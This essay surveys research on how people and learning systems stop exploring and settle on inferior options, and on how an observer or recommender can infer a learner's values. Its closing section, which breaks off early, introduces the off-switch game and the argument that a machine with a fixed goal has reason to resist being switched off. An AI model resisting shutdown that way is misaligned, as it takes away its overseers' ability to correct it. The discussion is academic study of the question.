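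Both shares leave out players who had not finished exploring by the relevant definition. If we include them, 42% of players in the long game and 74% in the short one had missed a fruit better than bread. Many who missed one might have found it with more time.

### What ignorance cost them

Efficiency is the points a player earned in a round divided by the most she could have earned if she had known all her values. Players could make mistakes in this game and still score well, so the last-round efficiencies of 90.7% and 95.4% are less impressive than they sound. With these values and odds, the best option in an average round, including bread, is worth about 74 points.

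A player who bought only bread would therefore reach an efficiency of about 88%. Compared with that baseline, players in the short game had gained very little from tasting by round 10, and those in the long game had closed a little over half the gap by round 20.

Players lost efficiency by running out of time as well as through ignorance. They earned nothing for a round if they failed to choose within a minute, and they earned nothing in 5% of all rounds in the long game and 7% in the short one. These rounds with no earnings account for about half of the efficiency lost over the whole experiment. If they were spread evenly over the long game, they could explain the entire 4.6% shortfall in round 20.

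Another comparison suggests that ignorance did matter. Players whose final choice was the best one according to the numbers on their screens had an efficiency of 95.0%. Their losses came from wrong guesses, since they had not run out of time or overlooked a better fruit they knew about. Players whose final choice did not fit the numbers did about as well, at 95.1%.

The sums were tiny. With an income of 3, a loss of 5% is about one cent a round. People might explore more carefully when more is at stake.

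### Whether the learning had stopped for good

Players tried fewer new fruits as the game went on. In the long game, they learned an average of 0.97 new values per round between rounds 2 and 6, and 0.08 between rounds 15 and 18. Delaney and colleagues reported 0.03 for round 20 in an earlier draft. Three quarters of the long game's players tried no new fruits in the last five rounds. Delaney and colleagues see this levelling off as support for their view that some goods would remain untried even in an infinitely long life.

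However, a curve can level off even while players are still trying new fruits. Suppose players had a fixed 10% chance of trying each untried fruit in every round. They would have tried 88% of the fruits by round 20, almost exactly as in the experiment. The curve would flatten because fewer untried fruits remained, but players would eventually try every fruit.

The slowdown was sharper than this. A fixed 10% chance would give about 0.20 new fruits per round between rounds 15 and 18, more than twice what Delaney and colleagues observed. So the remaining fruits were less likely to be tried than the earlier ones. Players may have rejected them for good, but the remaining fruits would also increasingly be rare ones or belong to players who explored slowly.

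Players may also have stopped testing doubtful fruits because the game was about to end. With two rounds left, there is little reason to test a doubtful fruit, even for someone who would gladly test it with a hundred left. The choices of players who stopped for this reason don't show what they would do in a game without an end.

The design also means that, in an endless version of the game, a patient and perfectly rational player would test every fruit that had any chance of being better than bread. Points were not discounted, so one earned in round 20 was worth as much as one earned in round 1. When the noise is 25, the formula's threshold falls towards 40 as the number of remaining rounds grows, and a fruit with a guess of 40 or less cannot be worth more than bread.

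The experiment shows that many people stop sampling while better options remain, in a game where a taste costs a cent or two. That is not enough to support Delaney and colleagues' claim that it bears out their warning about losses that could last forever. An experimenter could come closer to testing whether such losses are permanent with a game that has a fixed chance of ending after each round. Players would then always have the same expected number of rounds left, so they could not be stopping because the end was near.

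### Tastes that came from a computer

Because the software assigned the values, the experiment cannot show whether people discover their tastes or construct them. Delaney and colleagues say that they wanted to study which goods people try, and that they deliberately reduced learning to tasting.

In several ways this made learning easier than it is in life. The screen listed every fruit on sale with its current number, so players didn't have to remember what they had learned. A player who bought three fruits at once saw the value of each one separately. Della Lena and colleagues model a consumer who feels only the total enjoyment of a meal, and they find that she learns most when she meets goods one at a time. The software gave players that advantage even when they bought a mixture.

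Unlike the players, real shoppers can ask a friend about a food or imagine how it would taste, and Delaney and colleagues accept that imagining it might replace some of the trials. Shoppers also usually have more than a minute to decide. We therefore cannot assume that people outside the laboratory leave more options untried than the players did.

Every fruit of a given kind also gave the same result, so no player could give up on a good kind because she happened to get a bad one.

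## How one bad experience ends the sampling

Most things vary more than the fruits in the shopping game. A restaurant has good and bad nights, and a diner who goes on a bad one may never return. If she doesn't, her opinion of the restaurant will stay too low even though she has tried it.

Suppose a risky option gives +10 or −8 points with equal odds, for an average of +1, and the alternative is a sure 0. A learner who does not know the odds tries the risky option, tracks its average result, and drops it for good once that average falls below 0. Half of all such learners lose 8 points on the first trial and stop. Those who win the first trial are still 2 points up after one loss, but a quarter of them lose the next two trials and stop after the third. By then, five eighths of the learners have dropped the better option. If the others keep following this rule indefinitely, the share who ever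 drop it rises to about 85%.

After the first trial, half of the learners estimate the option at +10 and half at −8, so the average estimate is correct at +1. Those at +10 keep sampling, which brings their estimates down towards the true value, while those at −8 stop sampling and keep that estimate. After three trials the average estimate is −2, although none of the learners has made an arithmetic mistake.

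### Why an optimal learner can also quit

Giving up after one loss is hasty, but even someone who weighs the value of information perfectly can abandon the better option for good. Economists and statisticians study this as a bandit problem, named after slot machines ("one-armed bandits") whose odds players must learn by playing. In 1974 the economist Michael Rothschild applied it to a seller who does not know how many customers will buy at each price. *Price Experimentation with Strategic Buyers* explains that, for such a seller, choosing between prices is often like choosing between two slot machines. Rothschild found that a seller who experiments optimally may still settle on the wrong price and never discover the error.

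Suppose the learner is 90% sure that the risky option above pays +10 half the time, which would make it worth +1 on average. She gives a 10% chance to the possibility that it pays +10 only one time in ten, which would make it worth −6.2 on average. She expects 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 6.2 = 0.28 points from the first trial, so she tries it.

Suppose she loses five times in a row. A loss has a probability of one half if the option is good and nine tenths if it is bad, so each loss multiplies the odds that it is good by 5/9. Those odds fall from 9 to about 0.48, which is a probability of 32%. If her discount factor is 0.9, a good option is worth at most 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 points to her over unlimited trials, while with a bad one she loses 6.2 points on average on the next trial alone. Trying again is therefore worth at most 0.32 × 10 − 0.68 × 6.2, or about −1 point, so she should stop.

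A good option starts with five losses in 1 case out of 32, so at least 3% of these learners give up on it. They then take the sure 0, which gives them no information about the risky option, so their beliefs never change and they never go back. More patient learners give up less often, but some still do. With a discount factor of 0.99, nine losses in a row are enough to make a learner stop, and a good option starts that way in 1 case out of 512.

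Brezzi and Lai (2000), in *Incomplete Learning from Endogenous Data in Dynamic Allocation*, show that discounting leads to incomplete learning in a general class of bandit problems. The optimal strategy gives each option a score, the Gittins index, which combines the reward the learner expects from the option with the value of what she could learn from it. She always picks the option with the highest score. An unlucky run can push the best option's score below another's, and that score doesn't change while she leaves the option untried. She returns to it only if the other option's score falls far enough, which can't happen if the other option is a fixed, known payment.

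### The hot stove effect

Mark Twain remarked that a cat that sits on a hot stove will never sit on a hot one again, but will never sit on a cold one either. Denrell and March (2001) named the "hot stove effect" after this remark in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*. They argue that anyone who repeats what went well and avoids what went badly will tend to become biased against risky and unfamiliar options. This could explain why people and organisations often seem to dislike risk and resist change, which observers usually attribute to character or culture.

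Their learner does not calculate probabilities. After each trial, she moves her estimate part of the way towards the latest payoff:

new estimate = (1 − b) × old estimate + b × latest payoff.

The number b, between 0 and 1, is how fast she learns. Her estimate of an option she did not choose stays the same.

Suppose she starts with the correct estimate of +1 for the risky option and then loses 8 points. If b is 0.5, her estimate falls to −3.5 and she stops choosing it. If b is 0.1, her estimate falls only to +0.1 and she tries again. This illustrates Denrell and March's finding that slower learning reduces the bias, but in this example it only delays her quitting. Because b is fixed, her estimate keeps moving no matter how much experience she has, and a long enough run of losses will eventually come. With b at 0.1, eight losses in a row will make her quit, however well the option has done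 before.

Denrell and March also find less bias when the learner adapts less precisely, for instance by sometimes choosing an option that looks worse. Park and Puranam (2020), in *Learning what they think vs. learning what they do*, use a common rule of this kind. The probability of choosing an option is proportional to e^(r/τ), where r is its estimated value and τ sets how loosely the learner follows her estimates. If τ is 2, a learner who values the risky option at −3.5 still tries it about one time in seven. If b is 0.5, a single win then raises her estimate to +3.25 and she returns to it. But she will also keep trying options that really are bad.

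Sampling an option less after a bad start, without avoiding it completely, is enough to produce the bias. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, considers a learner who draws two payoffs from an option with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. She draws ten more if the first two average above zero, but only one more if they average below it. Her final average has an expected value of −0.14 and is negative 59% of the time. Ten more payoffs dilute an initial average of +1 to an expected +1/6, while one more payoff brings an initial average of −1 only to an expected −2/3.

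A learner who uses probability theory correctly gives less weight to a small sample. Denrell proves that the beliefs of such learners are right on average. He also proves that when payoffs and priors follow normal distributions, most of these learners still end up below their prior estimate, balanced by a minority with high estimates. Denrell notes that the bias disappears in the long run if sampling continues, so a learner stays wrong permanently only if they stop sampling or nearly stop.

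People do not always avoid an option after one bad experience with it. *Learning, risk attitude and hot stoves in restless bandit problems*, by Biele, Erev and Ert, reports two experiments in which the payoffs of the risky option changed over time. The typical participant did not become averse to risk, possibly because a bad result goes out of date when conditions change, which gives people a reason to try again.

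### Learning which beans to eat

Fazio, Eiser and Shook (2004), in *Attitude Formation Through Exploration*, tested what happens when people see results only for the options they choose. In their first experiment, 88 students played a computer game in which they had to survive on a planet of beans. The beans differed in shape and in number of speckles. A good bean gave 10 units of energy, a bad one took away 10, and every turn used up 1 unit whether the player ate or not. Players started with 100 units and received 5 cents for each unit left at the end. They saw each of 36 beans three times, and learned whether a bean was good or bad only if they ate it.

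Afterwards, the students sorted beans into good and bad without feedback. They correctly classified 77% of the bad beans they had seen in the game but only 61% of the good ones, where guessing would have scored 50%. During the game they had learned to avoid many of the bad beans, but they ate no more of the good ones at the end than at the beginning.

Each bean always had the same effect, so bad luck could not have misled anyone as it did in the example with +10 and −8. Players had trouble telling similar beans apart and remembering them, since no simple rule linked a bean's looks to its effect. As with Alice's fruits, players corrected the guesses that were too high and kept those that were too low.

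People might also learn bad beans better because they pay more attention to bad outcomes. To separate the two explanations, Fazio and his co-authors ran a second experiment with 208 students, using points instead of energy. Half the students saw a bean's effect only if they accepted it. The other half also saw what each rejected bean would have done. If attention were the explanation, both groups should have learned the bad beans better. The first group did, by a wide margin, but the second learned good and bad beans equally well.

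Overall accuracy was about the same in the two groups, so seeing the effects of rejected beans changed which mistakes people made more than how many. The gap did not depend on whether the instructions described the game as winning points or avoiding losses.

The gap depended on how much people sampled. In a later experiment with 137 students, good beans were worth +10 and bad ones −2 for one group, and +2 and −10 for another. The first group accepted 73% of the beans, compared with 63% for the second, and had a smaller gap between what they learned about good and bad beans. Smaller losses and larger rewards encouraged people to try more, as they do for Alice.

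Missing feedback explains only part of the players' pessimism. Fazio and colleagues also showed players beans that had never appeared in the game. Players tended to call these new beans bad, even if they had seen the effects of every bean they rejected during the game. They gave more weight to a new bean's resemblance to a known bad bean than to its resemblance to a known good one. In life, this could stop people from trying things that only look like something they disliked.

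### Learning traps

The bean players had to remember many separate cases, but people can also go wrong when one simple rule covers every case. In *The limits of learning*, Rich and Gureckis (2018) study "learning traps", which are false beliefs that persist even after extensive experience.

In one version of their task, people decide whether to approach cartoon bees. They lose points only when they approach bees with one particular combination of two features, such as two legs and single wings. Approaching any other bee earns points, and avoiding a bee earns nothing. Someone who loses points by approaching a few two-legged bees may conclude that all two-legged bees are dangerous. She then avoids them all, including those with double wings, which would have earned her points.

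The rule seems to her to work perfectly, because every bee she approaches gives her points. If the four combinations are equally common, she misses a third of the good bees and never finds out. About 45% of participants settled on a one-feature rule, and only about 20% learned the correct rule. When people also saw what the bees they avoided would have given them, most learned the correct rule.

Rich and Gureckis trace the trap to selective attention. People who have decided that legs matter stop looking at wings, so they fail to notice which two-legged bees are harmless. Selective attention usually helps people learn in complicated surroundings, but here it combines with avoidance to keep them from correcting a mistake. Participants still fell into the trap when the experimenters changed the task in ways that should have helped. The payoffs in this task were also fixed, so people can get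 stuck even without noisy outcomes or poor memory.

### Learning from somebody else's trials

Outside a laboratory, people rarely see what a rejected option would have given them, but they may see what it gave somebody else. Park and Puranam simulate two managers who hire from several types of candidate without knowing which type performs best. Each manager follows the updating rule above, so a manager who makes a poor hire of one type may stop hiring that type and keep a low opinion of it. If she can see how her colleague's hires perform, she may get new evidence about that type.

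Sharing opinions also helps the managers on average, but it makes their opinions more alike, so they hire more similar people and produce less evidence about other candidates. Park and Puranam find that observing each other's results works better than sharing opinions when there are few options, the differences between them are large and the managers have plenty of time. Neither manager has to know more than the other at the start, as long as they make different choices.

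### A strike on the London Underground

The experiments artificially reveal the outcomes of rejected options. A strike can do something similar by taking away people's usual option. Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2017), in *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation*, used travel-card records to follow commuters before, during and after a London Underground strike in February 2014. The strike closed many stations but not all, so only some commuters had to find new routes.

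About 5% of the commuters affected kept their new route after the strike. They had made the same journey many times and had good reason to want a quick one, yet a better route had been available all along. The effect was stronger where the Underground map distorts distances more, which suggests that some commuters had misjudged the alternatives because they relied on the map.

On an ordinary day, a commuter who tries a new route gives up her usual journey, which she knows will get her to work. During the strike many commuters couldn't make that journey, so they gave up nothing by trying another. Larcom and his co-authors argue that people normally experiment too little, and that the time the strike saved the minority who switched could outweigh the time everyone else lost.

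The other 95% may already have had the best route. Some may have judged the alternatives too harshly, because trains and buses are unusually crowded during a strike. The travel records don't show whether the people who switched had tried their new route before and had a bad journey, or had never tried it. The study is therefore good evidence that people can settle on an inferior option in daily life, but weaker evidence that a hot stove effect was the cause.

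### False notes in an AI agent's memory

AI agents that learn by keeping notes can get stuck in a similar way. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) placed 13 copies of an agent built on the language model Claude Opus 4.7 on a simulated island with hills, blocks, a rock and a ring. Each agent spent 30 hours there with no assigned task. Every hour the researchers reset the island and cleared the agent's working context, so it could carry knowledge forward only in text files it had written.

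The researchers then gave these agents several tasks and compared them with 13 newcomers, which were copies without notes. The experienced agents generally did better. Eight of them built more than two towers of five blocks within an hour, compared with two of the newcomers. But when asked to build a single tower as tall as possible, two of the experienced agents managed only four blocks, shorter than any newcomer's tower.

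Agent 7, one of the weakest builders, had a note in its files with the false claim that it could not stack blocks reliably by placing them and should throw them instead. Cloos and his co-authors erased every mention of this belief from the agent's files, then ran the edited and unedited versions five times each. The edited agent built significantly taller towers, so the belief had been harming its performance.

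A few failed attempts at placing blocks could lead to such a note, much as one burn makes the cat avoid stoves. A faulty inference could also lead to one. An agent in the same study concluded that the ring flew far because of its aerodynamic shape, although the simulation had no aerodynamics. A note that advises against an action makes the agent less likely to collect the evidence that would correct the note, and these agents rarely deleted anything they had written.

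Agent 7 was wrong about how to build a tall tower, and its notes did not cover whether tall towers are worth building. The case is still relevant to value learning because an agent that records which outcomes its user likes could preserve a mistaken entry in the same way, but Cloos and colleagues did not test that.

They suggest agents could correct one another by sharing their discoveries and beliefs, since different agents made different mistakes. Park and Puranam's model gives a reason to share the results of trials as well as the conclusions, because an agent that reads only "placing does not work" may stop trying it too. An agent can also correct itself by trying again. One agent had recorded as a fact that it could not place the rock on the ground, but it later tried from a greater height, succeeded, and used the rock as a step to reach the highest point on the island.

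## Inferring the values of a person who is still discovering them

An AI system that learns what someone wants by watching her choices has less evidence than she does, because it doesn't observe how much she enjoyed what she chose. If she stopped trying something because it cost too much or went badly once, the system gets no new evidence about it either, and it may mistake her habit for a settled preference.

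### A robot that sees requests but not rewards

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studied an early version of this problem. In each round, a person asks for one of several options, and a robot serves either that option or a different one. The person sees which option the robot served and the reward it gave, but the robot never sees the reward. For example, a viewer might ask for a genre of film every evening, where each film is a hit worth 1 or a miss worth 0.

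If the viewer knew her tastes and only sometimes asked for the wrong genre by mistake, the robot could serve whichever genre she had requested most often. Chan and colleagues prove that its total expected loss would then stay finite, no matter how long they continued. But the same robot can fail a viewer who is still learning her tastes. Suppose she always asks for the genre with the best average so far, and a few early disappointments put her off the genre she would like most. She then asks for another genre, the robot serves it, and neither of them tries the first one again.

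A better robot usually serves her most frequent request but occasionally serves each of the other genres, less and less often without ever stopping. Her averages then approach the true values, and the average loss per round falls to zero. This works for anyone who asks most often for the option with the best average so far, even if she also makes random mistakes. The robot must be able to overrule her, because a robot that only watched could not bring her back to a genre she had dropped.

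Someone who chooses better alone does not always do better with help. For example, a viewer might ask for the same genre again after a hit and a different one after a miss. She does badly alone because she abandons even an excellent genre after every miss. But the robot can always infer from her next request whether the last film was a hit. It therefore has all the information she has, and can use the best possible strategy for exploring on her behalf. A more sophisticated viewer bases each request on all her past results, so the robot can infer less about any one result from a single request.

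Chan and colleagues also show that if there are N options and the robot is to serve a wrong one with probability at most f, her requests must carry at least (1 − f) × log₂N − 1 bits of information about which option is best. With eight options and a 10% chance of error, that is 1.7 bits. In simulations of a dozen strategies, those whose first five requests carried more information tended to have lower losses with the robot's help (a correlation of −0.82).

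These simulations had four options and 50 rounds. The table shows the average number of hits the robot's help added when the robot knew the person's strategy, and when it wrongly assumed she already knew her tastes.

| How the person chooses | Robot knows her strategy | Robot assumes she knows her tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Stays after a hit, switches after a miss | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Best average so far, with 10% random choices | +2.13 | −3.95 |
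| Average plus a bonus for uncertainty, with some randomness | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Each option as often as she thinks it likely to be the best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Gittins index | −0.71 | −1.50 |

In four of the five cases, a robot that ignored the person's learning was worse than no robot. A robot that uses the wrong model of how the person learns can also do harm. One trained to help people who follow the Gittins index reduced the stay-or-switch viewer's hits by 2.21.

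All of these people were simulated. *Human-AI Learning Performance in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Pandya, Huang and colleagues, 2018) paired real people with artificial agents and also found that an agent's performance alone does not necessarily predict the team's. *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (Koller, Patten and Vincze, 2021) simulated a person who was too averse to risk. Even though the robot had an exact model of her bias, it raised her average return only from 82 to 84, which was not a statistically significant gain. An unbiased learner got 100.

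### Two models of a learner

A system that can only watch a person has a harder task. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) examines what such a system can infer about a person's values while she is still learning to act on them. The answer depends on what we assume about her learning, and the paper considers two models of that learning.

A learner's regret after T choices is the reward she would have got by always taking the best action, minus the reward she actually got. She is a no-regret learner if her regret grows more slowly than T, so that her average regret per choice shrinks to zero. If her regret grows like √T, for example, it is at most about 10 points after 100 choices and 100 points after 10,000, so the average falls from 0.1 to 0.01.

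A Boltzmann-rational learner is more likely to choose actions she values more highly, but she never chooses one exclusively. As in Park and Puranam's hiring model, she chooses each action with probability proportional to e^(β × estimated value), so a higher β means that she follows her estimates more strictly. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that these estimates approach the truth. They take her largest error about any action at each step and assume that the sum of these errors grows more slowly than the number of steps.

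They measure the observer's success in three ways. The best-response distance is the reward lost by taking the action that is best under the observer's estimate. A stricter measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between a Boltzmann-rational person's choice probabilities under the estimated and the true values. The strictest is the largest error in any of the estimated values. For each measure, they add up the error over all steps, and the observer succeeds if the sum grows more slowly than the number of steps.

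### Thrillers and documentaries

Suppose a viewer has settled on thrillers, which are worth 1.0 to her, and the observer does not know whether documentaries are worth 0.9 or 0. If she is a no-regret learner, the observer can still find her best action by copying her. At each step it assigns a value of 1 to her last choice and 0 to everything else. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so its first guess loses at most 1 point, and after that it repeats her choices one step late. Its total loss is therefore at most 1 plus her regret. If she lost 4 points while finding out that she liked thrillers, the observer loses at most 5.

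The observer can't do the same for the other values. A viewer who chose thrillers from the first evening and never watched anything else has no regret whether documentaries are worth 0.9 or 0, and she behaves the same in both cases. If the observer guesses 0.45, it is wrong by 0.45 every evening, which adds up to 45 after 100 evenings and 450 after 1,000. Any other guess is worse in one of the two cases. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use this argument to prove that for every estimation method, there is a no-regret learner for whom the total error grows in proportion to time. The same is true if we compare choice probabilities instead of values.

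The missing value makes no difference while thrillers are available. Suppose the service withdraws them, leaving documentaries and comedies, and the observer knows that comedies are worth 0.5 to her. If the observer considers the two possible values of documentaries equally likely, it expects 0.45 from them and picks comedies. If documentaries are actually worth 0.9, she loses 0.4 points every evening. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Jiang, 2017) raises this concern about systems that act for the same person in a series of different tasks, since an estimate that fits the person's behaviour in one task may fail in the next.

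Taking an option away can also be informative. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), an experimenter learns an agent's rewards by building walls in its maze and watching where it goes instead. Even the best of 1,300 methods that used a single maze left a large error. Taking thrillers away for a week would be a similar experiment. If the viewer knows she likes documentaries because she once watched them with a friend, she will now choose them, but if she has never seen one, her choice shows only what she expects.

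### Why a less decisive viewer reveals more

A Boltzmann-rational viewer keeps watching some documentaries even when thrillers are available. Suppose these are the only two genres, β is 5, and thrillers are worth 1. Once she knows her tastes, she chooses documentaries on 38% of evenings if they are worth 0.9, but on only about 0.7% if they are worth 0. The observer can therefore infer the difference in value from how often she chooses each genre. If she watches 62 thrillers and 38 documentaries, the difference is about ln(62/38)/5, or 0.1.

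Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this method works. Her viewing record can mislead the observer because of chance and because she made her early choices before she knew her tastes. The effect of chance on the observed frequencies shrinks roughly as 1/√t after t choices. The early choices also matter less over time, because the proof assumes that her total error grows more slowly than the number of choices. If her total error over T choices grows as √T, the observer's grows only slightly faster, as √(T log T).

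The observer must then convert frequencies into values, which magnifies errors about things she rarely chooses. If it overestimates the share of documentaries by one percentage point, its estimate of their value changes by about 0.01 when the true share is 38%, but by 0.18 when the true share is one in 150. The observer also has to know β. If it believes β is 10 when β is actually 5, it will infer that every difference in value is half its true size.

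The guarantee applies only after she has chosen every action at least once. Before that, the formula would give an untried genre a value of minus infinity.

A similar result holds when the person moves between situations, or states, and an action's value includes what it leads to later. The observer then estimates values separately for each state, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues weight its error in each by the square root of the share of time she has spent there. If she makes 1% of her choices on aeroplanes, errors about what she wants on an aeroplane have a weight of 0.1. A state she never enters has a weight of zero. A small weighted error therefore does not mean that the observer's estimates are accurate for states she has never entered, though it seems fair not to penalise the observer for missing data. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also state, without a separate proof, that if she is a no-regret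 learner, copying her last action in each state loses at most the number of states plus her regret.

Two conjectures remain open, one for a single state and one for several. In both, the conjecture is that some method can predict a Boltzmann-rational learner's choice probabilities with a total error that grows no faster than about √T. Part of the single-state case already follows from the proven results. If every estimated value is within 0.1 of the truth, acting on the estimates loses at most 0.2, and the predicted choice probabilities must also be close to the true ones. But the proven bound, unlike the conjectured one, gets worse when the learner rarely chooses some action.

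The two models lead to different results because the Boltzmann-rational viewer loses points by making the choices that inform the observer. If documentaries are worth 0.9, she loses an average of 0.04 points an evening for as long as she keeps watching, so she is not a no-regret learner.

Neither model describes someone who permanently settles on an inferior option. If a viewer never discovers that she would prefer documentaries to thrillers, her regret grows in proportion to time. The bound of 1 plus her regret still holds, but it allows the observer's loss to grow in proportion to time too, and an observer that copies her loses that much. She also isn't a Boltzmann-rational learner in the required sense, because her estimate of how much she would like documentaries never approaches the truth. The positive results therefore assume that the person will eventually find out what she likes,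 or at least what she likes best. The shopping game and the London strike showed that people do not always find this out.

### Reading values from the course of learning

The viewer in the impossibility proof never explored. Most people do, and an observer who knows how someone explores can estimate an option's value to her from when she drops it. In *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) consider a learner who tries all remaining options in turn and drops one when its average falls more than 2√(2 ln T/n) below the best, where T is the total number of choices she will make and n is how often she has tried each remaining option. If she makes 100,000 choices, as a viewer of short clips might, and her best option is worth 1, she drops documentaries after about 90 tries if they are worth 0, but only after about 9,200 if they are worth 0.9.

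Guo and colleagues prove that the accuracy of any such estimate is limited by how often she tried the option, and that the observer generally needs four times as many tries to halve the error. A learner who spends less time on inferior options is therefore harder to learn from. The timing of her choices must also depend on her values. If she tries genres at random for a fixed number of evenings and then settles on the best, she may still be a no-regret learner, but the observer finds out only which genre she settled on.

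Economists have more success with bidders in online advertising auctions, whom *Econometrics for Learning Agents* (2015) treats as no-regret learners. Suppose an advertiser settles on a bid that brings 10 clicks for $10, when a higher bid would have brought 20 clicks for $40. If she has no regret, a click must be worth at least $1 to her, or she would not bid at all, and at most $3, or she would bid more. Allowing a regret of $5 widens the range to between $0.50 and $3.50. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) also describes how a smaller regret narrows the range of possible values. This works because the analyst knows what the other bids would have brought, so the only unknown is the value of a click. For the viewer, the value of documentaries is a separate unknown, and her choice of thrillers puts only an upper limit on it.

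All these methods try to infer the person's true values, but her behaviour depends on what she believes. In *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026) therefore try to infer the beliefs instead. They study learners who choose at random, with probabilities that depend on how good each option seems and how uncertain the learner is about it. An observer who knows how uncertain the learner was at the start and how much rewards vary can calculate her current uncertainty by counting how often she has tried each option. The observer can then use her choice probabilities to work out how much worse she thinks each option is than her favourite.

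This works only while she is exploring. Once she chooses thrillers almost every time, very different beliefs about documentaries produce nearly the same behaviour, so a tiny error in the estimated probabilities becomes a large error in the estimated belief. Petriconi and colleagues ran simulations with four options, and the share of choices from which they could recover beliefs fell towards zero as the learners settled. They also point out that the method could expose sensitive preferences. If she wrongly expects to dislike documentaries, an accurate estimate would reproduce her mistake, and an assistant that acted on it would keep avoiding documentaries for her.

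### Whether to recommend what she has never tried

A recommender system could suggest a documentary to find out how much the viewer values them. Suppose she has never seen one, and as far as she and the system know, documentaries are equally likely to be worth 0.9 or 0 to her. If the system persuades her to watch one tonight instead of a thriller, which is worth 1.0, she loses 0.55 points on average. Learning the answer doesn't benefit her while thrillers are available, because she would still prefer a thriller even if documentaries were worth 0.9.

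Knowing whether she likes documentaries would be useful if thrillers disappeared, but she would give up less by trying one then. The alternative would be comedies, worth 0.5, so trying a documentary would lose her only 0.05 points on average. Having tried one in advance would save her just 0.25 points on the first evening without thrillers, so the system should wait. The answer changes if she would have to commit without a trial, say by buying a subscription to a single genre for 300 evenings. Knowing her taste would then be worth 0.2 points an evening, or 60 in all, and testing documentaries now would be worthwhile even if the chance of losing thrillers were only 1%. A system that can ask her has another option, though asking also has a downside.

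A user may keep rejecting a recommended item because she has misjudged it. *Learning from a Learning User for Optimal Recommendations* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2022) studies this problem in a model where the system offers two items at a time and sees only which one she takes. The system can still learn to make good recommendations if her estimates improve, but its guaranteed performance is worse the more slowly she learns. If her learning never converges, the system's loss grows in proportion to time.

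A system that can't see a user's rewards has a harder time learning what she values, even if she is willing to explore. *Learning the Optimal Recommendation from Explorative Users* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2021) models a user who rejects an item only if another seems clearly better. Her rejections are unreliable until she has had enough experience, so the system has to provide that experience before it can rely on them. For a typical user in this model, the system needs about ten times as many recommendations to cut its chance of picking the wrong item from 1% to 0.1%, compared with about one and a half times as many if it could see her rewards.

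A system can also learn less by recommending too often. In *Deviation-Based Learning* (Komiyama and Noda, 2021), users know things that the recommender does not, and it learns from them when they depart from its advice. If it always recommends an option, users start following it blindly before it has finished learning, and it can no longer learn from their choices. It learns considerably faster if it makes no recommendation when several options look about equally good.

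*Modeling User Exploration Saturation* (Ayiku, Emebo and Osei, 2026) used past records of film ratings and music listening to look for a limit to how much novelty is useful. Making recommendations more varied often stopped helping after a point, and sooner for users with short histories. But one of the main measures was whether the list contained the item the user chose next, so a film the user would have loved but never found counts as a bad recommendation. The study is therefore weak evidence against suggesting untried things, because the main reason to suggest them is to help people find such films.

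A bad suggestion can waste the viewer's evening but still help other people, because the service can learn from her reaction and use it to advise those with similar tastes. *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* (Raghavan and Slivkins, 2018) describes exploration as a burden that a system's future users impose on its current user.

A service that tries to keep the total loss from testing low may place all of that loss on the people with the worst alternatives. Baek and Farias (2021), in *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining*, give an example with two groups that share one uncertain option. Suppose the option is a new documentary series whose true value is 0.5 for everyone. One group would otherwise watch something worth 0.6 and the other something worth 1.0. Each test means a loss of 0.1 points for a member of the first group and 0.5 for a member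 of the second, so the policy with the smallest total loss tests the series only on the first group, and the second group gets the information without losing anything.

Baek and Farias propose measuring how much less each group loses than it would by learning alone, and choosing the policy that maximises the sum of the logarithms of these savings. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so this rules out any policy that leaves a group with no saving. In a case study on dosing the blood thinner warfarin, where the groups were patients of different races and ages, the rule spread the savings more evenly and raised the total loss only slightly.

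## Agents that must pay to learn what is wanted

A system that is unsure what a person wants can ask her. Answering takes her time and attention, so the system has to decide whether what it might learn justifies asking.

### What an answer is worth

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) retells an example by Stuart Russell in which an assistant can book an expensive hotel for a traveller. As far as the assistant knows, the booking is equally likely to have any value to her between −40 and 60 points. Not booking is worth 0. If the assistant books at once, it expects 10 points. If it asks first, there is a 60% chance that she says yes, and the bookings she would accept are worth 30 points on average. If she says no, it doesn't book. Asking first therefore has an expected value of 0.6 × 30 = 18 points, which is 8 more than booking at once.

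In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers the expected utility of an agent of the standard kind. Such an agent assigns probabilities to the ways the world might be, revises them by the rules of conditional probability, and takes the action with the highest expected utility. If P(k) is the probability of answer k, and E(a | k) is the expected utility of action a after that answer, then

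Σₖ P(k) × maxₐ E(a | k) ≥ maxₐ Σₖ P(k) × E(a | k).

The left side is the value the agent expects if it asks before choosing, and the right side is the value it expects if it chooses now. The left side can't be smaller, because the agent can ignore what it learns. The difference is the value of information, which is zero if the same action would be optimal after every answer.

Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, points to a forerunner of Good's argument in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson. The philosopher Frank Ramsey had sketched a version in the 1920s, in a note first published in a journal as *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (Ramsey, 1990).

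The proof depends on assumptions that Skyrms spells out in *The Value of Knowledge*. Finding out about something must not spoil it, as happens in a film when Costello, who has to keep a match dry, lights it to check. The agent must also be certain that it will revise its beliefs correctly and then choose the best action.

An agent should seek information only if its value is greater than the loss from getting it. If the traveller loses 9 points by answering, the assistant should book the hotel without asking, even though there is a 40% chance that she doesn't want it.

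### The off-switch game

The same calculation appears in an argument about whether people could switch off an advanced AI system. A machine with a fixed goal has a reason to resist, because it usually can't achieve the goal once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead models a robot that wants whatever the human wants but is unsure what that is. The robot is considering an action worth U to the human. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either approve it or switch the robot off.

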